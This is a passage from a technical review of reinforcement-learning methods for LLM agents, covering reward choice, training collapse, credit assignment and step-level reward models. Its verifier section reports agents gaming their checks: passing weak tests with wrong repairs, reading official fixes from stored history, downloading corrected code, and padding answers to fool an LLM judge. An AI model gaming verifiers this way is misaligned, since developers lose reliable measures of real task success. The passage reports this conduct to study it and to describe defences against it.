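Wu and colleagues conclude that small models need staged rewards, that the 7B model does best with a dense one, and that pass/fail rewards are insufficient for long tasks. The results support these conclusions only weakly. With 1,000 test tasks, the difference between two success rates has a 95% margin of about 4 points, and variation between training runs could widen it. The pass/fail reward is within 1.1, 3.3 and 1.9 points of the best reward at the three model sizes, and these gaps are all smaller than that margin. A safer conclusion is that reinforcement learning at least tripled success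 in every case except the staged reward at 7B, which fell slightly short, and that model size mattered far more than the choice of reward.

The reward did make a difference on other kinds of task. The researchers tested the same agents on seven sets of factual questions with a Wikipedia search tool. The fine-tuned 7B model averaged 41.9%. Training with the dense reward lowered its average to 36.7%, while the semi-sparse reward raised it to 42.9%. A developer who tested only on travel planning would have missed the dense reward's harm to question answering, because that reward produced the best travel plans.

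Training only on hard tasks gave the worst results, as expected when every attempt in a group can fail. The 3B model reached 25.9% after training only on hard tasks, 45.3% after training only on easy ones and 49.9% after training on a mixture. Methods that encourage exploration helped when successes were rare. The 1.5B model reached 30.1% with GRPO and about 37% with two variants, one of which discards groups whose rewards are all the same. At 7B, ordinary GRPO was about 4 points ahead of both variants. The largest model tested had 7 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether these results hold for models the size of T1. The study also tested training with failing tools, which is relevant to the scheduling of faults.

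### When training collapses

Outcome rewards can push an agent into a narrow routine. *RAGEN* (2025) trained agents on simple games such as Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and found that varied reasoning gave way to fixed phrases. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey, describes this "Echo Trap" as a retreat to cautious outputs that earn short-term rewards. With GRPO the routine can sustain itself, because eight identical attempts usually get the same reward and give the agent nothing to learn from. Warning signs include a shrinking spread of rewards, erratic changes in the randomness of the agent's output (its entropy) and spikes in the size of the updates. Entropy does not always reveal the problem. *RAGEN-2* (2026) found agents whose reasoning varied between attempts at one task but hardly depended on the task. Comparing the reasoning across different tasks would expose this.

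Small models' scores can collapse to zero. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (Hao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that GRPO training on 300 multi-turn tool-use questions lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 3.5% to 0%, and that of Qwen3-1.7B from 12.5% to 1.5%. The models began to misuse the special markers that open a tool call or end a turn, and eventually wrote empty calls. Much of the underlying skill survived. On another benchmark, the trained 1.5B model scored 0% with its usual call format, but 24.8% when the benchmark imposed a different one, close to the untrained model's 26.0%. Alternating reinforcement learning with supervised training on correct solutions prevented the collapse, but somewhat reduced performance in unfamiliar formats.

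Training can also collapse late, after a long period of improvement. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, tested for this by repeatedly training a 4-billion-parameter model on 160 software tasks, each of which it had solved at least once in four attempts. With a sound method, the model should eventually master such a small set. With two public training recipes, its success rate rose to about 70% and then became unstable, and with one of them it had collapsed by the eleventh pass through the tasks.

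The harness was part of the cause. When the agent wrote a malformed tool call, the harness returned a hint and let it continue. If the attempt succeeded, training reinforced the malformed call along with the rest of the attempt. Liu and colleagues changed the harness to end an attempt with zero reward at the first invalid or duplicate call. The success rate reached 74.5% but collapsed on the 42nd pass, because the software that reads tool calls was still silently correcting some errors. Checking the agent's raw output as well stopped the collapse. After further fixes, such as making the copies of the model that generate attempts match the one being trained, the success rate reached 95.8%. The strict rule lowers the error rate, but it ends the attempt before the agent can practise recovering from a malformed call.

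The researchers use a simple formula to show why even mild instability matters. If the agent learns unmastered tasks at rate g and forgets mastered ones at rate d, the mastered share levels off at g/(g + d). An agent that learns 9% of the unmastered tasks per pass and forgets 1% of the mastered ones levels off at 90%, however long training continues.

A model can forget how to solve tasks without a visible drop in its training reward. In a longer run on 7,500 tasks, Liu and colleagues stopped training on tasks once the model had solved them in all eight attempts, but kept counting them as solved. The 4B model's single-attempt success on SWE-bench Verified peaked at 64.2% and fell by 8.6 points over the next 200 training steps, while the adjusted reward hardly moved. When the researchers retested the retired tasks, the average reward had fallen from about 0.95 to 0.85. A 9B model's score on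 the same tasks stayed at 0.97. Developers can detect this forgetting by occasionally retesting tasks that the agent has mastered.

Averages can also hide problems within a single attempt. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) separates text the agent writes before its first tool call from text it writes afterwards. After tool calls, the agent is often in situations that are unlikely under the reference model, where small changes in probability produce large ratios. A token whose probability rises from 0.1% to 0.4% has a ratio of 4, while one that rises from 50% to 50.3% has a ratio of about 1.006. In the paper's experiments, the most extreme ratios after tool calls grew steadily while the average reward, loss and entropy looked stable. This is a reason to monitor the two kinds of text separately, but it doesn't prove that a run will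 fail, because the experiments were small and short and measured this warning sign rather than a fall in task success.

### Passing the verifier without doing the task

Training reinforces whatever the verifier accepts. Liu and colleagues checked 17,861 software tasks whose tests correctly separated the broken code from the official fix. On 5,351 of them, or 30%, a plausible but wrong repair also earned full reward. They strengthened the tests for most of these tasks and trained two models on the same 4,889 tasks, one with the original tests and the other with the stronger ones.

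The model trained with stronger tests appeared to learn more slowly. After 250 steps it had mastered 29.0% of its training tasks, compared with 40.9% for the model trained with weak tests. But it scored higher on SWE-bench Verified at every comparison, and its 59.1% after 200 steps exceeded the other model's best score over 350 steps, 55.5%. Some of the apparent mastery under the weak tests must therefore have been false. Most of the paper's comparisons rest on a single training run per condition, but this one is unusually direct because only the tests differed.

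An agent can also find the answer without solving the problem. In 60 attempts at SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, a 27-billion-parameter model used such shortcuts 19 times. It most often read the official fix from the project's stored history, and sometimes downloaded the corrected source code. Its success rate fell from 65% to 50% when Liu and colleagues blocked these shortcuts. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) warns that removing known leaks before training isn't enough, because an improving agent may find shortcuts that nobody anticipated.

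*Multi-step SWE* (2026) describes stronger protection. Its verifiers stop the agent's processes before scoring and run the agent's code under a restricted account that can't read the expected outputs or write the reward. They also generate fresh inputs for the optimization tasks, so the code can't return stored answers. T1 had no comparable protection during training. Its verifier ran inside the sandbox that the agent controlled, with no check for tampering, and the team relied on its audit of the tasks.

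Agents can also exploit verifiers that use a language model as a judge. During training on *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark of assistant tasks, an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its answers, which made the judge accept them by mistake. Adding a check on the answers' style stopped this.

The quality of the judge can also determine how long training remains useful. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two judges on written medical and scientific answers, which are single replies rather than agent tasks. The weaker judge agreed with a reference panel on 76–82% of decisions and the stronger one on 92%. The model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200, while the one trained with the stronger judge kept improving to the end. Even the stronger judge credited some things the panel rejected, so when the training reward rises, developers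 still have to check a sample of the successes against a verifier that the agent hasn't trained on.

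## Dividing the reward among the steps

Rewarding only the finished task doesn't show which steps deserve credit or blame, a problem called *credit assignment*. Zhang counts 56 methods for it published between January 2024 and July 2026, of which 35 deal at least partly with agents. The three methods in this section start from the final reward alone. None trains a model to judge whether a step is good, although one uses a critic, like T1's, to predict the final reward.

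The most direct way to judge an action is to save the environment just before it, try a different action, run both versions to the end and compare the results. Zhang proves that the average difference is an unbiased measure of the action's effect, provided the developer restores the whole state, including parts the agent can't see. But restarting a 40-turn attempt once from each of its turns takes 40 + 39 + … + 1 = 820 extra turns, about twenty times as many as in the original attempt.

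### Comparing actions taken in the same state

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, avoid the extra runs by finding comparisons that ordinary attempts already contain. Their method, GiGPO, works as follows:

1. The agent makes several attempts at the same task from the same starting point (eight in their experiments), and each attempt gets its usual GRPO advantage, Aᴱ.
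2. A program looks for environment states that occur more than once, such as the same web page or room. The repeats can be in different attempts or at different times in one attempt.
3. The program groups the actions that the agent took in each repeated state.
4. Each action gets a discounted return, Rₜ = Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ rₖ, which adds up the rewards from turn t onwards and shrinks each by a factor γ for every turn of delay.
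5. The step advantage, Aˢ, is the action's return minus the average return in its group, divided by the group's standard deviation.
6. The action's total credit is Aᴱ + ωAˢ. Feng and colleagues set the weight ω to 1.

Suppose the booking agent makes four attempts, with γ = 0.9. In the first three, it searches the code and gets the same list of two date functions. Attempt 1 opens the right function and succeeds. Attempt 2 opens the wrong one, sees that it handles invoices, repeats the search, then opens the right one and succeeds. Attempt 3 opens the wrong function, edits it and fails. Attempt 4 never finds the list and fails.

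| Action at the list of functions | Discounted return | GRPO advantage | Step advantage | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt 1: opens the right function, succeeds 3 turns later | 0.73 | +1.00 | +0.72 | +1.72 |
| Attempt 2, first visit: opens the wrong function, succeeds 5 turns later | 0.59 | +1.00 | +0.26 | +1.26 |
| Attempt 2, second visit: opens the right function, succeeds 3 turns later | 0.73 | +1.00 | +0.72 | +1.72 |
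| Attempt 3: opens the wrong function, fails | 0 | −1.00 | −1.70 | −2.70 |

Under GRPO, opening the wrong function has an average credit of zero, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. Under GiGPO, the average is −0.72, against +1.72 for opening the right function. Attempt 4's first action also gets a step advantage, because all the attempts start from the same state. Its later actions keep their −1.00 in states that occur only once. Individual credits can still be misleading. The wrong choice in attempt 2 gets +1.26, more than under GRPO, because the attempt recovered and succeeded.

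Only the discount separates the right choice from the wrong one within attempt 2. It penalises extra turns whether they were wasted or spent on careful work. With a discount of 0.9 per turn, a check that takes two extra turns and raises success from 60% to 70% has an average discounted return of 0.81 × 0.7, or 0.57, compared with 0.60 for skipping it. The step advantage would therefore count against the check, while the GRPO advantage would favour it.

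Feng and colleagues tested GiGPO on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores with up to 50 turns, and on WebShop, a simulated shop with over a million products. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and trained each method three times. With the 7B model, GRPO reached 77.6% on ALFWorld and 66.1% on WebShop, while the better of two GiGPO variants reached 90.8% and 75.2%. The strongest baseline at that size was PPO, an older method that trains a critic, with 80.4% and 68.7%. PPO's WebShop result varied by about 5 points between runs, so GiGPO's 6.5-point lead there could be due to chance, but its lead on ALFWorld is more convincing. Success fell when the researchers removed either of the two advantages, so the step comparisons supplement the result of the whole attempt.

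The method costs almost nothing to run. Grouping and comparing the actions took 0.54 seconds out of about 363 per training round, or 0.15%. (The paper gives the share as under 0.002%, which doesn't match its own timings.)

### When states don't recur

ALFWorld has a limited set of rooms and objects, and more than 65% of its distinct states occurred more than once, partly because the untrained agent kept repeating invalid actions. In a software task, two attempts that edit one line differently may never reach the same state again. If no state recurs after the starting one, only the first action gets a step advantage, and GiGPO gives the rest the same credit as GRPO would. For the booking repair, most matches would probably come before the first edit, so the later turns, where earlier mistakes show up, would get the least precise credit.

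Feng and colleagues suggest matching states that are similar, but even states with identical text can differ in ways the text doesn't show. Zhang gives a proof, which the following example illustrates. Suppose a server has a hidden fault in half of all attempts, the agent happens to restart the server in those attempts and no others, and every attempt succeeds. These records would look the same in two cases. In the first, restarting always works and not restarting fails when the fault is present, so restarting raises the average success rate by 50 percentage points. In the second, not restarting always works and restarting fails when there is no fault, so restarting lowers the rate by 50 points. No calculation from the text, the actions and the results can tell these cases apart. GiGPO is exposed to this problem whenever something outside the matched state, such as an earlier change to a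 file, affects both the agent's choice and the result.

### Comparing steps by their meaning

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Actions*, remove the need for exact matches. GRPO's baseline is the average success on the whole task, but an agent's chance of success changes as it works. Suppose the booking agent succeeds 25% of the time overall, but 80% of the time once it has found the right function. Measuring the later steps against 25% instead of 80% raises their average squared advantage from 0.16 to 0.46, which makes the updates almost three times as noisy. In a search experiment, the researchers found that this mismatch could grow large as they allowed more turns.

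Their method, hindsight policy optimization (HPO), compares all the steps the agent took with the steps from attempts that succeeded. The researchers call the successful steps the hindsight distribution, because they are the choices the agent would favour if it already knew the result. Comparing exact wording would be useless, since an agent can phrase the same search query in countless ways. HPO therefore uses a small language model to turn each step, meaning the situation and the action together, into a point in an "intent space" where steps with similar meanings lie close together. It then looks for the scoring function v that makes this difference as large as possible:

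average of v over successful steps − average of v over all steps

The scores of two steps may not differ by more than the distance between their points. A step scores highly if it lies in a region where successful steps are unusually common. The largest possible difference is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into the other. HPO rescales the scores to an average of zero and a fixed spread, which gives the step advantage Aˢ, and combines it with the GRPO advantage:

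A = (Aᴱ + ωAˢ) / (1 + ω), with ω = 0.5

Jiang and colleagues prove that the variance of v can't exceed D²/4, where D is the largest distance between two steps, whereas comparisons of exact wording have no such limit. But HPO rescales the scores before training on them, so the bound doesn't apply to the credit the agent receives. Evidence that HPO reduces noise therefore has to come from the experiments.

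Scoring by meaning also introduces a bias, because steps with similar wording can have very different effects. For example, editing the date function for bookings and editing the one for invoices may be close together in the intent space. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to give the year in which the earlier of two documentaries was produced. It gets +0.42 for its first search, +0.22 for its second and −0.47 for its final answer, even though the answer is correct. This is probably because failed attempts also end with an answer in much the same words, so answering doesn't distinguish success from failure.

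HPO can take its successful steps from the current batch of attempts or from a saved set. The researchers built the saved set by collecting eight correct attempts per question from the untrained model. With this set, unlike with GRPO, the agent can learn even when all its current attempts fail. But if the untrained model succeeds at a task 1% of the time, it needs about 800 attempts to produce eight successes, so the saved set doesn't help much with tasks the model rarely solves.

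On seven sets of factual questions with a search tool, the 7B model averaged 39.5% with GRPO, 40.5% with PPO and about 44% with both versions of HPO. These tasks allow at most four turns, so the results are weak evidence about long tasks. On TextCraft, a text version of Minecraft's crafting system with up to 30 turns, HPO reached 93%, PPO 89% and GRPO 87%. The paper gives no spread between runs for TextCraft. All the rates are whole percentages, which would fit a test of about 100 tasks. In a test that size, a 4-point gap could be due to chance.

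### Separating turns from tokens

In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined their critic's predictions in 2,048 attempts by a search agent. In the median attempt, differences between turns accounted for 89.5% of the variation in those predictions. Their method, MPO, therefore assigns credit to whole turns first and then adjusts it for single tokens.

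A turn's immediate effect, δₜ, is the critic's prediction at the start of the next turn minus its prediction at the start of this one. For the last turn, the final reward replaces the next prediction. The turn's credit adds a share of the credit for the turns that follow:

Aₜ = δₜ + λAₜ₊₁

The researchers set λ to 0.8. With λ = 1, a step's credit is the final reward minus the current prediction, which is the rule T1 used. The table shows the credits under both settings for a made-up booking repair that goes wrong and then recovers.

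| Turn | Predicted chance of success | Change | Credit, λ = 1 | Credit, λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the right function | 30% → 60% | +0.30 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Edits it wrongly | 60% → 20% | −0.40 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Repairs the edit | 20% → 70% | +0.50 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Runs the tests and finishes | 70% → success | +0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With λ = 1, the wrong edit earns more than running the tests. With λ = 0.8, it earns the least of the four turns and the repair earns the most. Training then subtracts the batch average, so the wrong edit may get negative credit. This depends on the critic detecting the mistake. If nothing in the output reveals the wrong edit, the critic's prediction may stay at 60% until a test fails, and the turn that ran the test gets most of the blame.

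Each token's credit is Aₜ + β(aᵢ − ā), where Aₜ is the turn's credit, aᵢ is a local estimate for that token, ā is the average of these estimates over the turn, and β is 1. The average credit across the turn's tokens therefore stays equal to Aₜ. Credit also fades once per turn instead of once per token. If it were multiplied by 0.95 at every token, a single 200-token turn would shrink credit from later turns to about 0.004% of its size.

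MPO also limits each update by clipping the probability ratio of the whole turn, whereas GRPO clips each token's ratio separately. If an update makes each of 100 tokens 1% more likely, each token's ratio is 1.01, well below a limit of 1.2, but the whole turn becomes 2.7 times as likely.

Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters and compared MPO with GRPO, PPO and three other methods. With the 4B model, MPO had a single-attempt success rate of 48.1% on BrowseComp-Plus, a web-research benchmark, compared with 43.8% for the best baseline and 39.3% for GRPO. MPO had the highest score on all nine measures at both model sizes. Some leads are tiny, such as 0.1 points on one benchmark with the 30B model, and the main results don't include the spread between training runs.

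Most of the gain seems to come from adjusting the credit for each token within a turn. With the same credit for every token in a turn, the 4B model scored 41.8% on BrowseComp-Plus, only about a point above PPO. Adding the token adjustment raised the score to 48.1%. Each setting had one training run, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the same pattern appeared on the other two search benchmarks.

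### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs | Extra cost | Suitable environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | Several attempts per task; states that recur exactly | About 0.15% of training time | Games, simulators and websites with fixed pages |
| HPO | Successful attempts, current or saved; a small model to represent meaning | About 0.8% of training time | Search and tool use, where many wordings express the same action |
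| MPO | A critic trained alongside the agent | A second model to train and store | Long tasks in which attempts rarely cross, such as software repair |

The suitable environments in the table are inferred from what each method needs, since no experiment here compares the three directly. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Ren and colleagues use GiGPO as a baseline, and none of the three papers tests its method on software repair.

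Whether a critic helps appears to depend on the size of the model. In the experiments by Feng and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues, PPO scored below GRPO or level with it on the smaller models, and 1 to 3 points above it on the 7B models. Jiang and colleagues also found that PPO learned slowly at first, because its critic needed time to become useful. A developer with a small model and a simulator that returns to the same states has good reason to start with GiGPO. A developer with a large model and attempts that run for hundreds of turns will probably need a critic.

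### Steadier agents or faster training

The table compares the results for the larger model in each paper. The turn limits are those used in training.

| Benchmark | Turn limit | GRPO | Best baseline with a critic | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 50 | 77.6% | 80.4% | GiGPO 90.8% |
| Search questions | 4 | 39.5% | 40.5% | HPO 44.1% |
| TextCraft | 30 | 87% | 89% | HPO 93% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 20 | 41.8% | 46.7% | MPO 50.3% |
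| Automation Bench | 50 | 5.0% | 14.2% | MPO 15.0% |

All three methods improved final success, so they did more than speed up training. The gains on long tasks are less clear because the main results don't show success by task length. On Automation Bench, which allows 50 turns, the critic-based baselines scored almost three times as high as GRPO, and MPO added less than a point. The credit from the critic therefore mattered far more there than MPO's way of dividing it.

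HPO has the best evidence of steadier training. In some of the 7B runs on search questions, GRPO's reward collapsed while HPO's kept rising. The spread between runs was 3.6 points for GRPO and 0.3 for HPO with saved successes. But the researchers tested a checkpoint every 50 steps and reported the best one, so the reported scores would not reflect a later collapse. Giving the step advantage more weight made the agent learn faster at first but perform slightly worse at the end.

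An agent can train steadily and still fail on some attempts, but only Ren and colleagues report repeated attempts. On BrowseComp-Plus, the 4B model trained with MPO led the better of GRPO and PPO by 7.2 points on one attempt, but by only 3.6 points when one success in 32 attempts was enough. This is consistent with MPO making the agent more dependable on tasks it could already solve sometimes. On HLE, a set of very hard questions, the lead grew from 1.4 to 5.8 points, which suggests that MPO enabled the agent to solve more questions occasionally, but not dependably.

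Claw-Eval, a set of tool-use tasks, is the most direct test because Ren and colleagues report both pass@3 (solved at least once in three attempts) and pass^3 (solved all three times). Of the tasks it solved at least once, the untrained 4B model solved 32% all three times. That share rose to 76% after training with GRPO, 77% with MPO and 80% with PPO. Reinforcement learning made the agent much more consistent, but dividing the reward more finely added almost nothing.

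## Training and using a step-level reward model

GiGPO and the other methods that divide the final reward can only score a step after an attempt has ended. A step-level reward model, also called a process reward model, is a separate model that reads the task and the trajectory so far and scores the latest step. A developer can use it during an attempt or to compare attempts that all failed. The agent, or a search over its actions, may find steps that the model scores too highly.

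### What the score means and where labels come from

Step-level reward models predict one of three things: whether a step is correct, how likely the agent is to succeed after it, or how much the step changed that likelihood. Suppose the booking agent opens the wrong date function, sees that it handles invoices and goes back. Opening it was a mistake, but the chance of success may have fallen only from 60% to 55%. Reading an unrelated file without error is a correct step that makes no progress. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), points out that a logically correct step doesn't necessarily make a correct final answer more likely.

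The most direct labels come from people who read trajectories and mark each step. This is slow and expensive, and most human-labelled data covers mathematics rather than agent tasks.

The second source is repeated continuations. The developer restarts the agent several times after each step, lets it finish, and counts the successes. This takes a lot of compute even with one run per step. A common shortcut labels a step 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise, but this loses a lot of information. With 16 continuations, a step that leaves a 10% chance of success is labeled 1 about 81% of the time, and one that leaves a 90% chance is labeled 1 almost always. The survey also describes OmegaPRM, which finds the first error by binary search. That would take about six checks in a 40-turn attempt instead of 40. None of these methods works after an action that the developer can't undo, such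 as sending a real email.

The third source is a stronger language model that labels the steps. This method needs few resources and no restarts, but the reward model also learns the stronger model's mistakes.

### AgentPRM: promise and progress

Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, train a model to predict both how close the agent is to success and how much each step helped. The first quantity, which they call promise, is the expected final reward after the agent takes the step. The second, progress, is the promise after this step minus the promise after the previous one. If Mₜ is the model's prediction after step t and Qₜ is the label, the training loss for the step is

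½(Mₜ − Qₜ)² + β[(Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁) − (Qₜ − Qₜ₋₁)]², with β = 1

The progress loss penalizes some errors more than others without adding a new target, since a model that matched every label would have zero promise loss and zero progress loss. If the labels for two consecutive steps are 0.4 and 0.6, predictions of 0.5 and 0.7 have the same promise loss as predictions of 0.5 and 0.5. Only the second pair has a progress loss, because it misses the improvement between the steps.

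To avoid repeated continuations, Xi and colleagues collect 16 ordinary attempts per task and compute labels with the rule that MPO uses for turns, with λ = 0.95. Without discounting, the label for a step one turn before the end is 95% the attempt's final reward and 5% the model's later prediction. Ten turns before the end, the final reward makes up about 60% of the label. The labels depend partly on a model that is still learning, but they need no restarts.

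The researchers tested the method on WebShop, on BabyAI (a grid world with keys, boxes and doors) and on TextCraft, with limits of 6 to 20 turns. Repeated continuations used 1.9 times as many tokens on WebShop and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI, and gave slightly worse results. Some of that difference may come from the any-success label used for the comparison. Removing the progress term also lowered performance.

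### DataPRM: a reward model that checks the data

The reward model in *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) is itself an agent. DataPRM has 4 billion parameters and scores the steps of agents that analyse data by writing code. Before it scores a step, it can run its own code on the data files and query other models about documents and images. Each check averages 2.6 turns and about 21,000 tokens, three times as many tokens as a reward model that only reads the trajectory.

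Qiu and colleagues built DataPRM because existing reward models missed silent errors, in which the code runs but the result is wrong. In one case, an agent reported that it had drawn a 5.5 km risk zone on a deforestation map, but the zone wasn't in the image. Existing models also penalized useful exploration. An agent that guesses a column name and gets an error message has learned something about the file, but the reward models often treated the guess as fatal. DataPRM therefore gives three scores: 1 for a correct step, 0.5 for an error that the agent can correct, and 0 for one that it can't recover from.

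The labels come from stronger models. The team generated tasks from data-analysis files on GitHub and had a 235-billion-parameter model attempt each one four times. They kept only the tasks where the four final answers weren't all the same, since these include failed attempts. The same model first labelled the steps and explained the errors, people checked the error categories, and DeepSeek-V3.2 assigned the final scores. This produced more than 7,000 training examples. In a check of 100 labels, 86 matched the human judgement, so roughly one training label in seven may be wrong.

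### Progress advantage: a score without a new model

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, compute a score from two models that a developer may already have: an agent trained with reinforcement learning and the reference model from before that training. The method rests on a common form of reinforcement learning that maximises reward but penalises the agent for moving away from the reference. If Q is the expected value of an action and β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

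π*(a) = π_ref(a) · exp((Q(a) − V)/β)

V is the value of the current state, set so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

Q(a) − V = β · log(π*(a)/π_ref(a))

The left side is the action's advantage, or how much better the action is than the agent's usual choice in that state. A token whose probability rose from 2% to 8% during training has a log ratio of +1.39, and one whose probability fell from 50% to 40% has a log ratio of −0.22. The developer combines these values over a step or a whole attempt, for example by averaging them. Oh and colleagues call the result the *progress advantage*. Computing it requires no labels, and its formula holds even when the environment responds unpredictably.

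The formula is exact only if training reached the best policy, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check this for most public models. They also extend the result to methods that clip probability ratios instead of using an explicit penalty. But clipping usually compares the agent with its version from the previous training round, so it doesn't keep the agent close to the original reference over hundreds of rounds.

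Many companies don't release the reference model, so the researchers usually substituted the base model from before any instruction training. To test how much this hurt the score, they trained a 3-billion-parameter agent on Sokoban from a known reference, then used the score to pick one of 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles. The chosen attempt always succeeded when they used the true reference, but using the base model was only 4.1 points better than choosing at random. A developer who trains the agent in-house should therefore keep the exact starting checkpoint to use as the reference.

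### Choosing among candidates at run time

The safest use of a step score is to choose between attempts or actions that the agent has already proposed. In best-of-N selection, the agent makes N complete attempts and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In beam search, the system scores several possible next actions, keeps the best few and continues from each. Neither method changes the agent's parameters, so a wrong score can spoil one result but can't affect how the agent behaves on later tasks.

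| Scoring method and test | Alternative | Success with alternative | Success with step score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPRM, WebShop, beam search (3B agent) | Model that predicts only the final result | 57.0% | 76.0% |
| AgentPRM, TextCraft, beam search (3B agent) | Model that predicts promise only | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| DataPRM, DABStep, best of 16 | Most common answer | 38.0% | 40.9% |
| Progress advantage, four benchmarks, best of 8 (Gemma4-4B) | Average attempt | 33.1% | 38.8% |
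| Progress advantage, four benchmarks, best of 8 (Qwen3.5-9B) | Average attempt | 54.7% | 62.1% |

AgentPRM's WebShop gain is the most convincing, at 19 points on 100 test tasks with a 95% margin of about 13 points. The TextCraft gain is about the size of its margin. The search takes a lot of compute because it keeps eight paths and tries eight actions from each, up to 64 actions per turn, and each path needs its own copy of the environment.

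DataPRM's advantage over majority voting is much smaller than its headline figures suggest. Qiu and colleagues report a gain of 11.28 points on DABStep, a data-analysis benchmark, which implies a starting success rate of about 29.6%. Majority voting over 16 attempts reaches 38.0% without a reward model, which accounts for about three quarters of the gain. On ScienceAgentBench, DataPRM solved 20 of 78 tasks, and majority voting solved 19 at its best. Qiu and colleagues call interaction with the environment critical, but in their comparison, letting the reward model run code on the data led to about four more solved tasks out of 450.

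The progress advantage helped on WebShop and on an airline customer-service benchmark. On the other two benchmarks, it did no better than one attempt in which the agent always picked its most probable token. Oh and colleagues chose the best way to combine the token scores separately for each test, which favours their method. However, they report that a single fixed choice still beat the baselines.

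A low score can also be a sign to the user that an attempt has probably failed. The usual measure of how well scores separate successes from failures is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance. On airline tasks, the progress advantage had an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.87 for four agents. On retail tasks, its AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.72, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, used as a judge, had an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.90 for three of the four.

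Choosing the best of many candidates can raise the whole system's success rate, but it leaves the agent's pass@1 unchanged. Success can also fall as the number of candidates grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a bad attempt that the reward model scores highly. When a 0.5-billion-parameter agent used beam search on WebShop with a model that predicted only the final result, success fell from 19.5% with the smallest search to 8.0% with the largest. After supervised fine-tuning, the same agent reached 30.5% without search.

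### Deciding where to spend training attempts

It is somewhat riskier to use the score to choose which training attempts the agent makes. In *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), the agent starts four attempts at each task. The system scores them at regular intervals, every 13 turns for software tasks. It copies the most promising attempts into two continuations each, continues the middling ones, and stops any whose score is more than 0.5 below the median. It also stops attempts that repeat the same action six times. All the attempts then form one GRPO group, and the final result still sets the reward for each.

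The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter agent on software repair tasks lasting up to 50 turns and tested it once on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

| Training method | Tasks solved | Attempts that ended properly |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 22.2% | 79.2% |
| Tree with random branching | 24.8% | 84.4% |
| Tree guided by a language-model judge | 26.0% | 90.8% |
| Tree guided by a step-level reward model | 27.2% | 92.2% |

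The 5.0-point gain over GRPO is just inside the 95% margin of about 5.3 points, and random branching accounts for half of the gain. Success also varied sharply with the scoring interval, from 27.2% when scoring every 13 turns to 23.4% at every 15, which is below random branching, and 24.6% at every 20. This irregular pattern looks like noise, and 27.2% is the best result among the settings tried on the same benchmark.

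Most of the improvement seems to come from the agent finishing more attempts before it runs out of turns. Assuming that every solved task was among the attempts that ended properly, the agent solved 28% of its finished attempts after GRPO and 29.5% after guided branching, so the quality of the repairs it submitted barely improved.

The gains were larger on FrozenLake, a game where the agent must cross a grid without falling into holes. A 0.5-billion-parameter agent succeeded 75.8% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GRPO and 56.3% for random branching. The score was based on the exact distance to the goal. This fits a finding, discussed later, that exact step rewards help but the step rewards developers usually have may not.

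The score can affect the reward by ending an attempt early, although Li and colleagues stress that it never changes the reward. An attempt stopped early gets the reward for its unfinished state, which is usually zero. If the score was wrong, training penalizes steps that might have led to success. Keeping the stopped attempts still improved the results, from 25.8% to 27.2% with the reward model, perhaps because GRPO needs failures to compare with successes.

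### Adding the score to the training reward

The riskiest use is to pay the agent for high-scoring steps, because training then looks for whatever the reward model overrates. There is one safe way to add such a reward, called potential-based shaping. The developer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), such as an estimate of the chance of success, and pays the following bonus for moving from state s to state s′:

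F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount applied per turn. Suppose the booking agent finds the right function, edits it and submits the repair. The potential is 0.2 at the start, 0.5 after the agent finds the function, 0.7 after the edit and 0 once the attempt ends. With γ = 0.9, the bonuses are as follows.

| Step | Bonus | Discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the function | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.25 | +0.250 |
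| Edits it | 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.13 | +0.117 |
| Submits the repair | 0.9 × 0 − 0.7 = −0.70 | −0.567 |
| Total | | −0.200 |

The bonuses add up to minus the potential of the starting state on any path through the task, because every intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once. Since all attempts at a task lose the same 0.2, the policy that was best without the bonus is still best with it, even if the potentials are badly wrong. However, the potential must be the same for every ending. If the agent could stop after the edit and keep a potential of 0.7, it would earn a bonus for giving up.

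A flat bonus for each plausible step doesn't cancel out over a trajectory. The next table compares potential-based shaping with a bonus of 0.1 per plausible step, assuming no discounting and a reward of 1 for success.

| Attempt | Outcome reward | With potential-based shaping | With 0.1 per plausible step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in 3 steps | 1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Succeeds in 13 steps, 10 of them needless | 1 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
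| Fails after 20 plausible steps | 0 | −0.2 | 2.0 |

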